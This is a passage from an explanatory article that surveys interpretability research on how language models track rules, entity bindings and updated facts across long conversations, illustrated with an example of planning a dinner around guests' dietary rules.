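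Many of these results show an advantage for the start of the context, which seems to conflict with the idea that models lose track of early constraints. In *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), models given about 50 sentences used the earlier ones more than the later ones, and shuffling the sentences changed the pattern only slightly.

But most chat applications put a system message before the user's first message, often followed by descriptions of tools the model can use. Suppose these take up 2,000 tokens and the user states the rule about Ana and nuts 200 tokens later. In a context of 10,000 tokens, the rule is 22% of the way through, whereas the first of 20 equal documents would cover only the first 5%. The first few tokens, which serve as attention sinks, are part of the developer's text.

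As the conversation grows, the rule's relative position moves closer to the start. In a context of 50,000 tokens, it would be only about 4% of the way through. The experiments don't show whether a rule benefits from being in the first few per cent of a text or only from being among its first few tokens. The rule also gets farther from the reply, and more text competes with it.

Information at the start may also lose its advantage in very long inputs. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that accuracy dropped most for information in the middle when the input filled no more than half of the context window. Beyond that, accuracy fell for information at the start but not at the end, so it depended on how close the information was to the end. A conversation of 10,000 tokens is far from the halfway point of a million-token window, but could pass it in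 a small model with a window of 16,000.

Short inputs may show no dip. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) detected none across 11 model setups with prompts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, though it could have missed a small one. An exploratory test with three times as many items suggested that a dip appears as prompts grow.

Studies that moved actual rules to different positions, such as Xu and colleagues', have so far found little effect. McMillan tested five positions in the coding agent's instruction file and found no U-shaped pattern, but the experiment could have missed a shallow one. McMillan suggests that the pattern may be strongest when the model is asked for one particular fact. A standing rule has to influence the reply even when the user's question doesn't refer to it.

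## How does a model keep straight what belongs to whom?

To respect Ana's rule, a model has to find the sentence about nuts and connect it to Ana. Researchers know in some detail how models make this kind of connection in short lists of simple facts. The hidden states of a name and of its fact carry matching tags, and the model can look up the fact by its place in the list, by the name, or by a direct pointer to the answer. Looking it up by place becomes less precise as the list grows. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from tests that end with a direct question, so it may not apply to a rule that nobody mentions again.

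### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts about two people. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to say which city Bob lives in. The model can't know this from its training because the pairing exists only in the text, so the link between Bob and Thailand must be somewhere in the hidden states.

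Feng and Steinhardt used activation patching to find how a model keeps track of what belongs to whom. They ran a model on two texts, copied the hidden states of a few tokens from one run into the other, and checked how the answers changed. Unlike a probe, patching can show whether information in the hidden states affects the answer.

They hypothesize that the model gives each person and the matching country a shared tag, which they call a binding ID. Alice and France carry one tag, and Bob and Thailand carry another. The tags don't depend on which names and countries the text contains. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag.

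If this is right, the hidden states at "France" contain nothing that matters for the answer except the country and its tag. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. Suppose another text begins with someone who lives in the capital of Peru. Copying the hidden states of "Peru" over those of "France" should change Alice's city to Lima and leave Bob's unchanged. Such swaps had the predicted effect in LLaMA 30B.

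The tags should also work wherever their tokens appear, which the researchers call position independence. To test this, they changed the position encoding so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, and the answers barely changed. When they moved the countries instead, the later country became slightly more likely as an answer about either person.

Feng and Steinhardt then swapped the tags alone. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to one hidden state and subtracted it from the other. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that was correct in the original text:

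| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model match each person with the other's country, and swapping both restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. In the dinner conversation, mixed-up tags could lead the model to attribute Ana's rule to Ben even though the user's whole message was still in the context.

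A model can also confuse entities when their tags are too similar. The researchers replaced the original tags in LLaMA 13B with other vectors. The model answered accurately when the two new tags were far apart, but when they were close together, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between two people. This is direct evidence that similar tags cause confusion, but because the researchers created the similarity themselves, it doesn't show how often tags become too similar in ordinary text.

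The tags work across different kinds of fact. With three people in the text, where chance was 33%, the model found the right country 88% of the time using tags estimated from the same task and 71% of the time using tags from a task about coloured shapes. The swaps also worked more reliably in larger models. But the researchers found one question-answering task in which the model linked entities differently.

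### Looking back for an answer

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe how a model processes facts so that it can answer a question that comes later. They used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink.

As the model reads, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It copies the marks of the character and the container to the token for the drink, where they work like an address. When the question names a character and a container, the model copies their marks to the position where it will write the answer. An attention head there uses these marks as a pointer to find the matching address. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. This first lookback returns only the drink's mark, such as "second drink", and another lookback then fetches the drink itself.

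A patching experiment with Llama-3-70B separates these two steps. In the original story, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the correct answer about Carla's drink is coffee. In the altered story, Carla comes first and the answer is tea. When the researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the altered run into the original run after layer 56, the answer changed to tea, so the hidden state already contained the word.

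Between layers 34 and 52, however, the answer changed to beer, which is wrong for both questions. The hidden state at those layers represented something like "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

Models seem to use a similar lookback for sentences about whether one character can see what another is doing. That could matter in a group where one person must not learn about a surprise. But Prakash and colleagues analysed only two-character stories about which the models answered questions correctly, so their results don't explain why a lookback fails.

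### Three ways to look up one fact

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger used lists of up to 20 people and found that models do not rely on place in the list alone. Their method uses two texts in which the same names and foods appear in different combinations:

| Place in the list | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
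| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the second run into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. Without this change, the model would answer "tea". If the copied state encodes "the second person in the list", the answer should become "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the answer should become "ale", because Ann loves ale in the first text. If it points directly to the word "pie", the answer should become "pie". The paper calls these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

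A direct pointer to the answer is easy to confuse with the answer itself, so the researchers tested which one the hidden state held. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first text. Copying the hidden state into the first text at the same layer as before did not make the model output "cod", but copying it one layer later did. At the earlier layer, the state held only a pointer, and the first text had no "cod" for it to point to.

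The model needs such a pointer when the answer comes before the word the question mentions. To answer "Who loves tea?", it has to find Tim, but it read "Tim" before "tea", so the hidden state at "Tim" contains nothing about tea. The hidden state at "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can read when it answers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two of their ten tasks, and two of the smaller models on all ten. The results were similar across models and tasks. In a list of 20 items, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last items, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The name and the pointer accounted for many of the other answers there. Most of the answers that none of the three explained were items close to the position that the copied state indicated. The pattern also held when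 the researchers varied the wording of each statement.

The 20% figure comes from an experiment that forces the three mechanisms to lead to different items, so it isn't an accuracy score. In ordinary text, all three lead to the same item. When the researchers made place in the list lead to the same item as either the name or the pointer, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave that item. Imprecise tracking of place in the list is therefore a problem mainly when the other two mechanisms are also weak.

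To see how the mechanisms combine, the researchers built a simple formula that gives each item in the list a score:

score of item i = place curve at i + name bonus (if i is the named person's item) + pointer bonus (if i is the item pointed to)

The place curve is a bell curve, narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each of the two bonuses goes to a single item. For Gemma 2 2B on one task, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale where 1 means identical. The paper reports this as 95% agreement, but it doesn't mean that the formula predicted 95% of answers. A formula based on exact place alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability.

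### Number of people or amount of text?

Place in the list became less reliable for middle items as the researchers lengthened the list from 3 to 20 items. The padding test described earlier suggests that the extra text was not the main cause, because the results for each shorter list changed little when the researchers padded it to the length of the 20-item list.

However, this test added only as much text as 20 short statements. In another experiment, the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between the statements, bringing the total to about 10,000 tokens, the length of the dinner conversation. The pattern stayed stable as the text grew tenfold, but beyond that the lookup by name weakened and the place curve spread out. At 10,000 tokens, almost no information about place remained for the first half of the list, except for the first item.

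Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) also found, in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, that added text lowers accuracy. They listed pairs of entities and tasks, added filler, and asked for one entity's task. With eight pairs, median accuracy across eight open models was 54% without filler and 20% after 256 tokens of it. The models had at most 12 billion parameters and the answers were single words, so a large chatbot would probably do much better. But the results suggest that the number of guests and the length of the conversation both matter.

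The number of guests may not be a problem when there are only three. Position alone could explain lookups among two or three entities in earlier studies, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that it became unreliable only in longer lists. This fits the earlier finding that strong models did about as well with three speakers as with two.

### Competition for attention

Attention weights offer one possible reason why extra guests could cause trouble. Suppose an attention head is looking for Ana's diet, each guest's diet takes up one token, and nothing else in the text receives a noticeable score. If Ana's diet scores 3 higher than each of m rivals, its attention weight is:

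exp(3) / (exp(3) + m)

This comes to 95% with one rival, 69% with nine and 51% with nineteen. These numbers illustrate the formula and are not measurements from a model. To keep 95% against nineteen rivals, the head would need an advantage of about 5.9.

The formula is the same as for attention dilution, but here the competing text resembles the target. An attention head that retrieves diets can easily give low scores to thousands of tokens about train times. Another guest's diet adds only a few tokens, but they are harder to score low because they resemble the ones the head retrieves. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that accuracy falls steadily with the logarithm of the number of similar items before the target, though its tests mostly concern values that later text replaces.

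Even at 51%, Ana's diet would get about 20 times as much attention as any single rival. Whether the remaining attention does harm depends on how the model uses it. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested this in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models read a list of letters and judged whether each letter matched the one a fixed number of places earlier.

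When models missed a true match, the most important attention heads had usually attended to the right letter. They attended more to a neighbouring letter in only 7% to 16% of misses, depending on the distance. Gong also sharpened the attention of the three most important heads. This raised the median score for how well the models separated matches from non-matches, where 0 is chance, by only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters were in the other positions raised it by 0.60.

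Another type of error does involve attending to the wrong place. Models often reported a match when the same letter had appeared one place too early or too late, and in more than 90% of those errors the heads attended more to a neighbouring letter than to the target. But a probe could distinguish these false matches from true ones almost perfectly, so the hidden states contained the information needed to avoid the mistake.

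Competition for attention therefore explains little of the difficulty in this task. Information from other items seems to interfere after the heads have found the right one. A model could likewise attend to Ana's rule and still let Ben's and Chloe's preferences affect her plate. But the guests have names, unlike the letters in the list, so the balance between the two causes could be different at the dinner.

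### Confusion between neighbours

If the place curve is wide, the model should be more likely to assign Ana's rule to the guest mentioned next to her than to one further down the list. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) altered hidden states in CodeLlama-13B, and about 80% of the resulting errors named an object one place away from the target. The neighbouring answers in *Mixing Mechanisms* also came from models with altered hidden states.

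Ravulapalli and Chadha studied mistakes that models made without such interference. They found that when a model named the wrong task, it chose one from a neighbouring pair no more often than chance would predict. An item's place in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong, with fewer errors for early items. The similarity between the hidden states of the entity names added almost nothing to that prediction.

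These findings don't contradict Feng and Steinhardt's, because a name's hidden state contains much more than its binding tag. But they give little reason to expect that the guests a model confuses will be those with similar names or those mentioned one after the other.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured how many pairs a model could handle before losing half of its advantage over chance. The median was 3 pairs for models trained with older methods and 16 for newer ones. They acknowledge that longer lists also contained more text, so the limit may not depend on the number of pairs alone.

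### A correct link that goes unused

A model may still hold the correct link when it gives a wrong answer. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of 16 models doing the same kind of test with eight entity-task pairs. In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to analyse, the probes recovered the correct task in about 32% of wrong answers on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. When the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the entity in the question, the probes' answers changed with it, so the probes were not just picking up the most recent task in the list.

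The team then pushed the models' hidden states toward the answer the probe had found, without supplying the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. A push of the same size in a random direction corrected far fewer errors, so this is better evidence than a probe alone. But for most of the wrong answers, the probes did not recover the correct link, so many of the failures may have a different cause.

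The result did not hold for links that applied only within a stated part of the text. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe recovered 28% of these links after the model answered wrongly, close to the rate for guessing. A rule for one part of an evening, such as no alcohol until the speeches are over, may therefore be harder to recover than a permanent one. The probes did almost as poorly when a later instruction had replaced the original link.

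In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found another kind of unused information. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters and trained probes on its hidden states. At the tokens describing one character, the hidden states also encoded the previous character's traits, in a largely separate way. They call these two representations the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

The model used the prior-entity slot, which held a copy of Alice's trait in Bob's description, to work out who came after Alice in the list and to notice when two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But it did not use that slot for simple questions such as who was tall. Changing Alice's trait in the hidden states of her own description changed the answer, while changing the copy in Bob's description had virtually no effect. Counting the places where a probe finds a guest's rule can therefore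 overestimate how many places the model can retrieve it from.

This limitation may explain why some sentences confuse models. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", each followed by a sentence that reversed the roles for drinks. The model then has to store two links at the word "food", one to Alice and one to Bob. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and several much larger models often failed too. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded even when the facts were combined.

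A user who writes that Ana avoids nuts and Ben insists on them creates the same difficulty. It should matter less with the strongest models, but outside researchers can't access their hidden states, so the study couldn't show how they handle it.

### From a direct question to a lasting rule

Some of this evidence goes beyond one-line facts. Bogdan and Lindsey used four-sentence character descriptions that implied a trait without naming it. The same slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and information from the user remained detectable for longer than information from the assistant. These results, and the tags that worked across different tasks, make it plausible that models link guests to diets in a similar way.

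Following a rule is a harder case than answering a question. In the experiments on looking up facts, the last sentence named a person or a fact, and all three mechanisms in *Mixing Mechanisms* start from that word. "Now give me the menu" names neither Ana nor nuts, so it is unclear what would start the lookup. If the model lists a separate dish for each guest, "Ana" appears in the reply before her dish, and the lookup can start from there. But if it chooses one dessert for everyone, it may write "almond tart" without first naming any guest.

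A shared dessert also requires the model to use every guest's rule at once. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that a model's success on single questions is weak evidence that it can do this. If a model finds each of eight guests' rules 95% of the time, it could find all eight in between 60% and 95% of conversations, depending on how often its failures fall in the same conversations. If the failures are independent, the figure is about 66%.

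The model then has to apply what it finds. In these tests, the answer is usually a word from the text or, as with France and Paris, a fact closely tied to it, but Ana's rule requires the model to recognise that marzipan contains nuts and then leave it out. The tests also link each fact to a particular entity, so they don't show how a model stores a rule that belongs to the whole group, such as the budget.

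They also don't explain the mistakes in MSI-Bench, such as giving Ray's shellfish rule to the grandmother. That benchmark measured only what the assistants said and did, and a swapped tag, interference from another person's request, or a misheard voice could produce the same booking.

Activation patching could test whether the mechanisms apply to lasting rules. Researchers could write two versions of the dinner conversation, one in which Ana avoids nuts and Ben avoids pork, and one with the rules exchanged. Both would end with a request for separate plates that mentions no names or diets. If swapping only the tags on the rules moved the nuts from Ben's plate to Ana's, the model would be using the same kind of link for a rule that the request didn't mention. Repeating the test with a single shared dessert would show whether the link still affects the reply when it names no guests.

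## What happens when a constraint or a fact changes?

When the user says that Ben now eats pork, the old rule stays in the context with its hidden states unchanged. The model has to work out which statement holds whenever it writes something that depends on the answer. In models whose hidden states researchers can inspect, much of this work seems to happen only when a question requires it, and the old statement keeps some of its influence. The typical error is then to follow a rule that the model should have dropped, which is the opposite of the error with Ana's nuts.

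### No running record

A model could keep a running record as it reads, so that after Ben changes his mind, some hidden state encodes "Ana: no nuts; Ben: no restrictions; budget: 60 euros". Or it could leave all the statements as they are and combine them when needed.

Two studies from 2026 test this with a task that Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023. In the original version, a text describes what is in each of seven boxes and then lists changes, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues looked for a running record of the boxes' contents in CodeLlama-13B by training probes on the hidden state of the last word in that unfinished sentence.

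The probes could tell whether an object was in the box in question almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other probes, which predicted the box each object was in, were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. So when answering, the model held the contents of the box it needed and little about the others. Its representations of the sentences describing the changes didn't contain an updated list for the affected boxes either.

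The model also didn't seem to work through the changes one by one. If it had, the probes would have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later layers, but they found no such order. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel once the question is clear. Transformers can learn to combine changes layer by layer, as small models that other researchers trained on simplified tasks did. Tang and colleagues suspect that ordinary text makes this less necessary because it names the objects outright.

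If the same holds for rules, the assistant has no entry for Ben to correct when he changes his mind. It has two sentences about Ben and pork, and it has to reconcile them when it decides what to serve him. But a probe finds only information stored in a form simple enough for it to read, so it could have missed a more complicated record.

### Removal by suppression

After an object is removed, a model that gathers the relevant statements still finds that object and has to leave it out of its answer. Tang and colleagues traced how CodeLlama-13B does this. When the text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the hidden state at "jar" acquires what they call a remove tag, which makes "jar" a less likely answer than the other objects in the text. When they erased the tag, the model's answers included the jar again.

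The hidden state at the box number also encoded that the jar had left Box 2, but erasing that information there had no effect. The signal the model uses is therefore tied to the jar regardless of which box it is in. Removing an object from one box also made it a less likely answer to questions about other boxes.

This shortcut always works in the original task, because no object appears in two boxes. Tang and colleagues worked out when it should fail and wrote 300 texts for each of three cases. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out:

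| Case | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removal applies to a box without the object | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object | There are pills in Boxes 0 and 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

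Erasing the tag repaired 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two cases, with the researchers choosing the best layer for each. It repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's failures when the object came back. In that case, the model must also track that the peach went into the box after it was removed, and erasing a tag doesn't help with the order of events.

Withdrawing Ben's pork rule would be safe under this mechanism as long as nobody else avoids pork, but withdrawing a rule that two guests share could be dangerous. Suppose neither Ana nor Chloe can eat nuts, and the user later reports that Chloe's allergy test came back negative. If the model suppressed the nut rule regardless of whose it was, Ana would lose her protection too. Nobody has tested this with rules, but it would be easy to check whether having several people in a conversation makes updates more dangerous in this way.

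Models would have done better to rely on the information attached to the box number, which records where the removal applies. That information became harder to read with each further change in the text, while the cruder signal on the object stayed about as strong. Tang and colleagues think this may be why models track changes better when they write out their reasoning, which breaks a long series of changes into shorter ones.

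### Swaps

A swap poses a different problem. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses a version of the box task in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the items of Box S and Box R, the model must state what Box R contains. The instruction doesn't mention any object, so it has no word like "jar" to carry a remove tag.

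The study used activation patching on four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. As in the binding experiments described earlier, each box shares a tag with its original contents. The swap doesn't change these tags. When the question mentions Box R, the model replaces Box R's tag with Box S's and uses the new tag to find "sock" in the sentence where it first appeared. Copying hidden states at the point of the answer changed the result more than copying them at the end of the swap sentence, which also suggests that the model applies the swap mostly when it answers.

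A small part of the network carries out the exchange. In the Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, Oh and Demberg kept the outputs of 38 of the 672 attention heads and replaced the rest with averages. The model still ranked the right object highest among the candidates 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the complete model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group of heads determines which part of the text the model attends to. When the researchers gave these heads the attention pattern from a text with the boxes in the opposite order, the model's scores shifted toward the rabbit, the object at the position the heads now attended to.

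In both studies, the original pairs survive a change and the model applies the change when it answers. Exchanging tags is safer than using a remove tag because only the exchange keeps track of which boxes the change concerns. "Ben and Chloe have swapped, so it's Chloe who doesn't eat pork" might therefore cause fewer errors than "Ben no longer minds pork", although it sounds more complicated. This comparison is speculative, and Oh and Demberg mainly explain how models get swaps right.

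### The old statement keeps its influence

Booking dialogues are closer to the dinner conversation. Dokme and Heck tested eight models from four families on two collections of these dialogues, MultiWOZ and SGD, in which users look for things like hotels and restaurants. The model has to turn the conversation into a database search. Each constraint in the search has a type, such as price range, and a value, such as "cheap".

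Just before the model wrote its search, probes could identify fairly well which types of constraint were active, but they were much less accurate at identifying the values. They identified a value 96% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, at the words where the user had stated it, but only 18% to 31% of the time three turns later, when the model was about to act.

The model had not necessarily lost them. When Dokme and Heck supplied the name of the constraint type, as if the model had just begun to write that part of the search, the figure rose to between 62% and 94%. The model seems to fetch a value when it reaches the place where the value belongs, much as CodeLlama gathers the contents of a box once it reaches the box's name in the question. In a search, the price range field prompts the model to look up the price. This is a concern for menus, because they have no field that would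 prompt it to look up what Ben no longer minds.

After a user changed a value, both the old and new values stayed readable where the user had stated them. Across 304 such changes, probes chosen to tell the two values apart correctly identified the old one there 87% to 90% of the time and the new one 89% to 94% of the time. At the point where the model had to act, however, probes identified the current value with only 48% to 59% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the larger models still chose correctly in most cases that their probe got wrong, so they must use information that the probe missed.

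A value can be readable without influencing a model's answers, so Dokme and Heck tested its influence by blocking later tokens from attending to the words that stated it. The models' accuracy on that value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking other passages of the same length made almost no difference.

They then wrote 214 pairs of dialogues for each model, identical except for a closing remark that either left a value in force or replaced it. Blocking the original statement reduced the model's preference for that value by an average of 14.7 on a logarithmic scale when the value was current and 6.3 when the user had replaced it. Some reduction was expected in both cases, because the block hid the only mention of the value. The smaller reduction after a replacement shows that replacing a value does weaken the original statement's influence. But the statement still had considerable influence,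 since a reduction of 6.3 corresponds to dividing the odds by about 550.

The balance also shifted toward the old statement as the conversation went on. At the turn when the user made the change, all eight models depended more on the new statement than on the old one. Four turns later, four models depended on both about equally, and the other four depended more on the old one. In Ben's case, the assistant might fully account for "pork is fine" in its next reply but less so after a few messages about trains. However, the block covered only the original wording of each statement, not later repetitions. If later text had repeated the new value, a model could have relied on the repetition and depended less on the original wording without any harm.

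Dokme and Heck tested whether old statements cause errors by replaying searches in which a model had used an outdated value, this time with the old statement hidden. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) by Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 (39%) by Llama-8B, while hiding unrelated text corrected 7% to 11%. The result is direct evidence that the old statements caused many of these errors, though more than half of Llama-8B's errors remained.

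### Three kinds of omission

Sometimes a model leaves a constraint out of its search altogether. Dokme and Heck sorted these omissions by hidden state, as described earlier, and then tried the same repair on all of them. They added the name of the missing constraint type to the search and let the model fill in the value:

| What the measurements showed | Omissions by Qwen-7B | Repaired in Qwen-7B | Repaired in Llama-8B |
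|---|---|---|---|
| No sign that the type of constraint was active | 230 | 48% | 13% |
| Type active, but the model favoured a wrong value | 38 | 13% | 4% |
| Type active and no wrong value favoured | 197 | 93% | 49% |
| Unclear | 222 | 55% | 13% |

When the measurements showed nothing wrong, just reminding Qwen-7B that the field existed was enough nearly every time. The reminder seldom helped when the model favoured a wrong value, as it would with an outdated rule. If the assistant is still using an old rule that Ben avoids pork, reminding it to consider Ben's diet will bring back that rule.

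The method partly produces this pattern. The researchers sorted the omissions by supplying the name of the constraint type and checking which value the model preferred. Unsurprisingly, supplying the name again works best where the model didn't prefer a wrong value. The results are still useful for choosing a remedy, and Dokme and Heck went on to build a controller that uses such measurements to correct searches. But the results are weaker evidence that the groups have separate causes inside the model.

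### Many versions of the same fact

Ben changed his mind once, but some facts, such as the number of guests, change many times, and each change leaves another outdated version in the context. *Unable to Forget* measures how this affects recall. Wang and Sun gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories. The value for "visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, with updates to other categories such as "tools" and "landform" mixed in. At the end, the models had to give the latest value for each category. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400.

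They also found that the wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the right category. Accuracy fell even when the total length stayed constant, so the outdated values did harm apart from the length they added. Telling the models to forget the earlier values, or to focus on the latest ones, helped very little. When the updates were grouped by category instead of mixed together, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates, which differed between models, and then collapsed.

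When a value changes, a model can return an old value of the right variable. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this error stale binding in *When Context Changes*. In their simplest test, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on long texts in which the value never changed. Its accuracy fell as old values accumulated in texts of the same length, and 331 of its 333 wrong answers were old values of the variable it was asked about. Longer texts made errors more frequent only when they contained old values.

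Mentioning an outdated value can make a model use it again. In dialogues about preferences, Qwen2.5-7B gave the outdated answer at least 75% of the time when the user had mentioned the old preference again shortly before the question. Some of those mentions could have meant that the user had changed back, so Guo and colleagues repeated the test with remarks that clearly described the old preference as past. Moving such a remark closer to the question, with the wording unchanged, raised the share of outdated answers from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either position. With a model like Qwen2.5-7B, a user who says "remember when Ben wouldn't touch pork?" just before asking for the menu could lead it to apply the old rule again.

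When a model answered with an outdated value, the current value was usually still available inside it. In these cases, a probe at the point of the answer gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to attention. In Qwen, old values' share of the total attention to old and current values was 19 percentage points higher when the model answered wrongly. In the small Pythia-160M, they corrected 38% of the outdated answers by removing the attention heads that most favoured old values, compared with 9% by removing random heads from the same layers.

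Old values take attention away from the current one, just as other guests do in the formula given earlier, so each further version reduces the current one's share. Outdated versions are harder to distinguish from the current one than another guest's diet is, because they share the same name. Two statements about Ben and pork match a request about Ben's plate almost equally well. The newer statement won't necessarily score higher, because the effect of rotary position encoding can rise as well as fall with distance.

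A model that registers an update correctly may still fail to apply it later in the conversation. In cases where Pythia-160M had failed, Guo and colleagues repaired its internal representation at the update, using one from a successful run. This corrected 93% of the errors when the question followed immediately, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first. An assistant that replies "Noted, pork is fine for Ben" has shown that it understood the change, but its reply gives little assurance that a menu it writes thirty messages later will reflect it.

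Recent models have largely overcome the simple version of this problem. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer to 32 of 36 questions, even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Recent models still fail when the changes depend on one another. Guo and colleagues wrote logs in which parcels move between 16 slots through 2,048 handoffs, and asked which parcel was in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine more of its attempts hit the output limit. Both models answered all 40 when the text simply stated the final contents. One misread handoff can make everything after it wrong, so these logs test long calculation, which planning a dinner rarely requires, at least as much as the choice between an old and a new statement.

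### Withdrawing one rule among several

In all of these experiments, the model has to give a fact or a search term. Zhu measured what happens when a user withdraws a rule about how to write something. The user asks for a Python function and states two, five or eight rules, each requiring an extra empty function with a particular name. Later the user withdraws one of the rules. A program then checks whether the function required by that rule is still in the code.

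When unrelated turns separated the rules from the withdrawal, Qwen3-8B, a small model, relapsed in 1.1% of cases with two rules, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. The rates were lower when the withdrawal followed immediately, but they still rose with the number of rules. The much larger Qwen3-Max never relapsed in 600 cases, and neither did Kimi K2.7 Code in 594.

The user withdrew only one rule each time, so the increase came from the rules still in force. They all had the same form as the withdrawn one, and the model had to leave out one item from a list of similar items. That resembles the interference between similar facts more than forgetting. The model never relapsed when Zhu gave it a list of only the rules in force, which also suggests that the old text caused the relapses.

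In these tests the model wrote code only once, at the end, so it can't have been following the withdrawn rule by copying its own earlier answers. In an ordinary conversation, several replies might already contain the unwanted function, giving the model more examples to imitate. Zhu's rates could therefore be too low for long conversations, although nobody has measured the difference.

With five rules, the relapse rate was about 23% immediately after the withdrawal and hardly changed over the next few turns. This seems to conflict with Dokme and Heck's finding that models came to depend more on the old statement as the conversation continued, but the two studies measure different things. Zhu counts bad replies, while Dokme and Heck track what a model's preferences depend on, which can shift without changing the reply. Zhu's count is more direct evidence of how often a withdrawn rule returns,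 but it covers only one small model, conversations in Chinese and a single kind of programming rule.

A model can correctly list a rule as withdrawn and still follow it. Varshney and Yadav trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out which rules were active and which the user had withdrawn. After training, its lists were correct in 92% of turns with familiar kinds of rule, but it went back to following withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before. In the same way, an assistant could list Ben's pork rule as withdrawn and still leave out the ham.

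The dinner conversation has only three constraints, and they have little in common. Based on Zhu's figures, even a small model would probably allow ham for Ben. Mistakes would be more likely with eight diners who each had a similarly worded restriction, such as "no nuts" or "no dairy".

### Changes that the user only implies

Suppose Ben avoided pork because he was on a diet before an operation, and the user later mentions that the operation went well and Ben is eating normally again. The user never mentions pork, but the reason for the rule no longer applies. *STALE* (2026) highlights such cases, where new information invalidates an earlier statement without contradicting it and may share no words with it. A memory system that only looks for contradictions would keep the rule.

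In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on such changes. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 163,000 tokens per user. Occasionally, an event in a user's life changes what they want from the assistant. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. Later, the model must choose the reply that suits her best from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

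The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so the options that looked obvious were mostly wrong. Scores were low even when preferences had never changed, and averaged only 2.7 points lower when they had.

When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. All 25 models exceeded the expected rate, so the tendency is real, but it is small on this measure. Part of it may arise because the old preference was the only wrong option the user had expressed, so a model with only vague recall of the conversation would be more likely to pick it.

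The 29.2% figure may also be too low. The share was 38% on questions from one of the three models that generated the data. It rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the conversations to state preferences more plainly, and to 59% when they left only hints. Multiple choice can also hide errors based on old preferences. In a separate test by Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with and without answer options, but old preferences made up 82% of its errors when it answered freely and 29% when it chose from a list.

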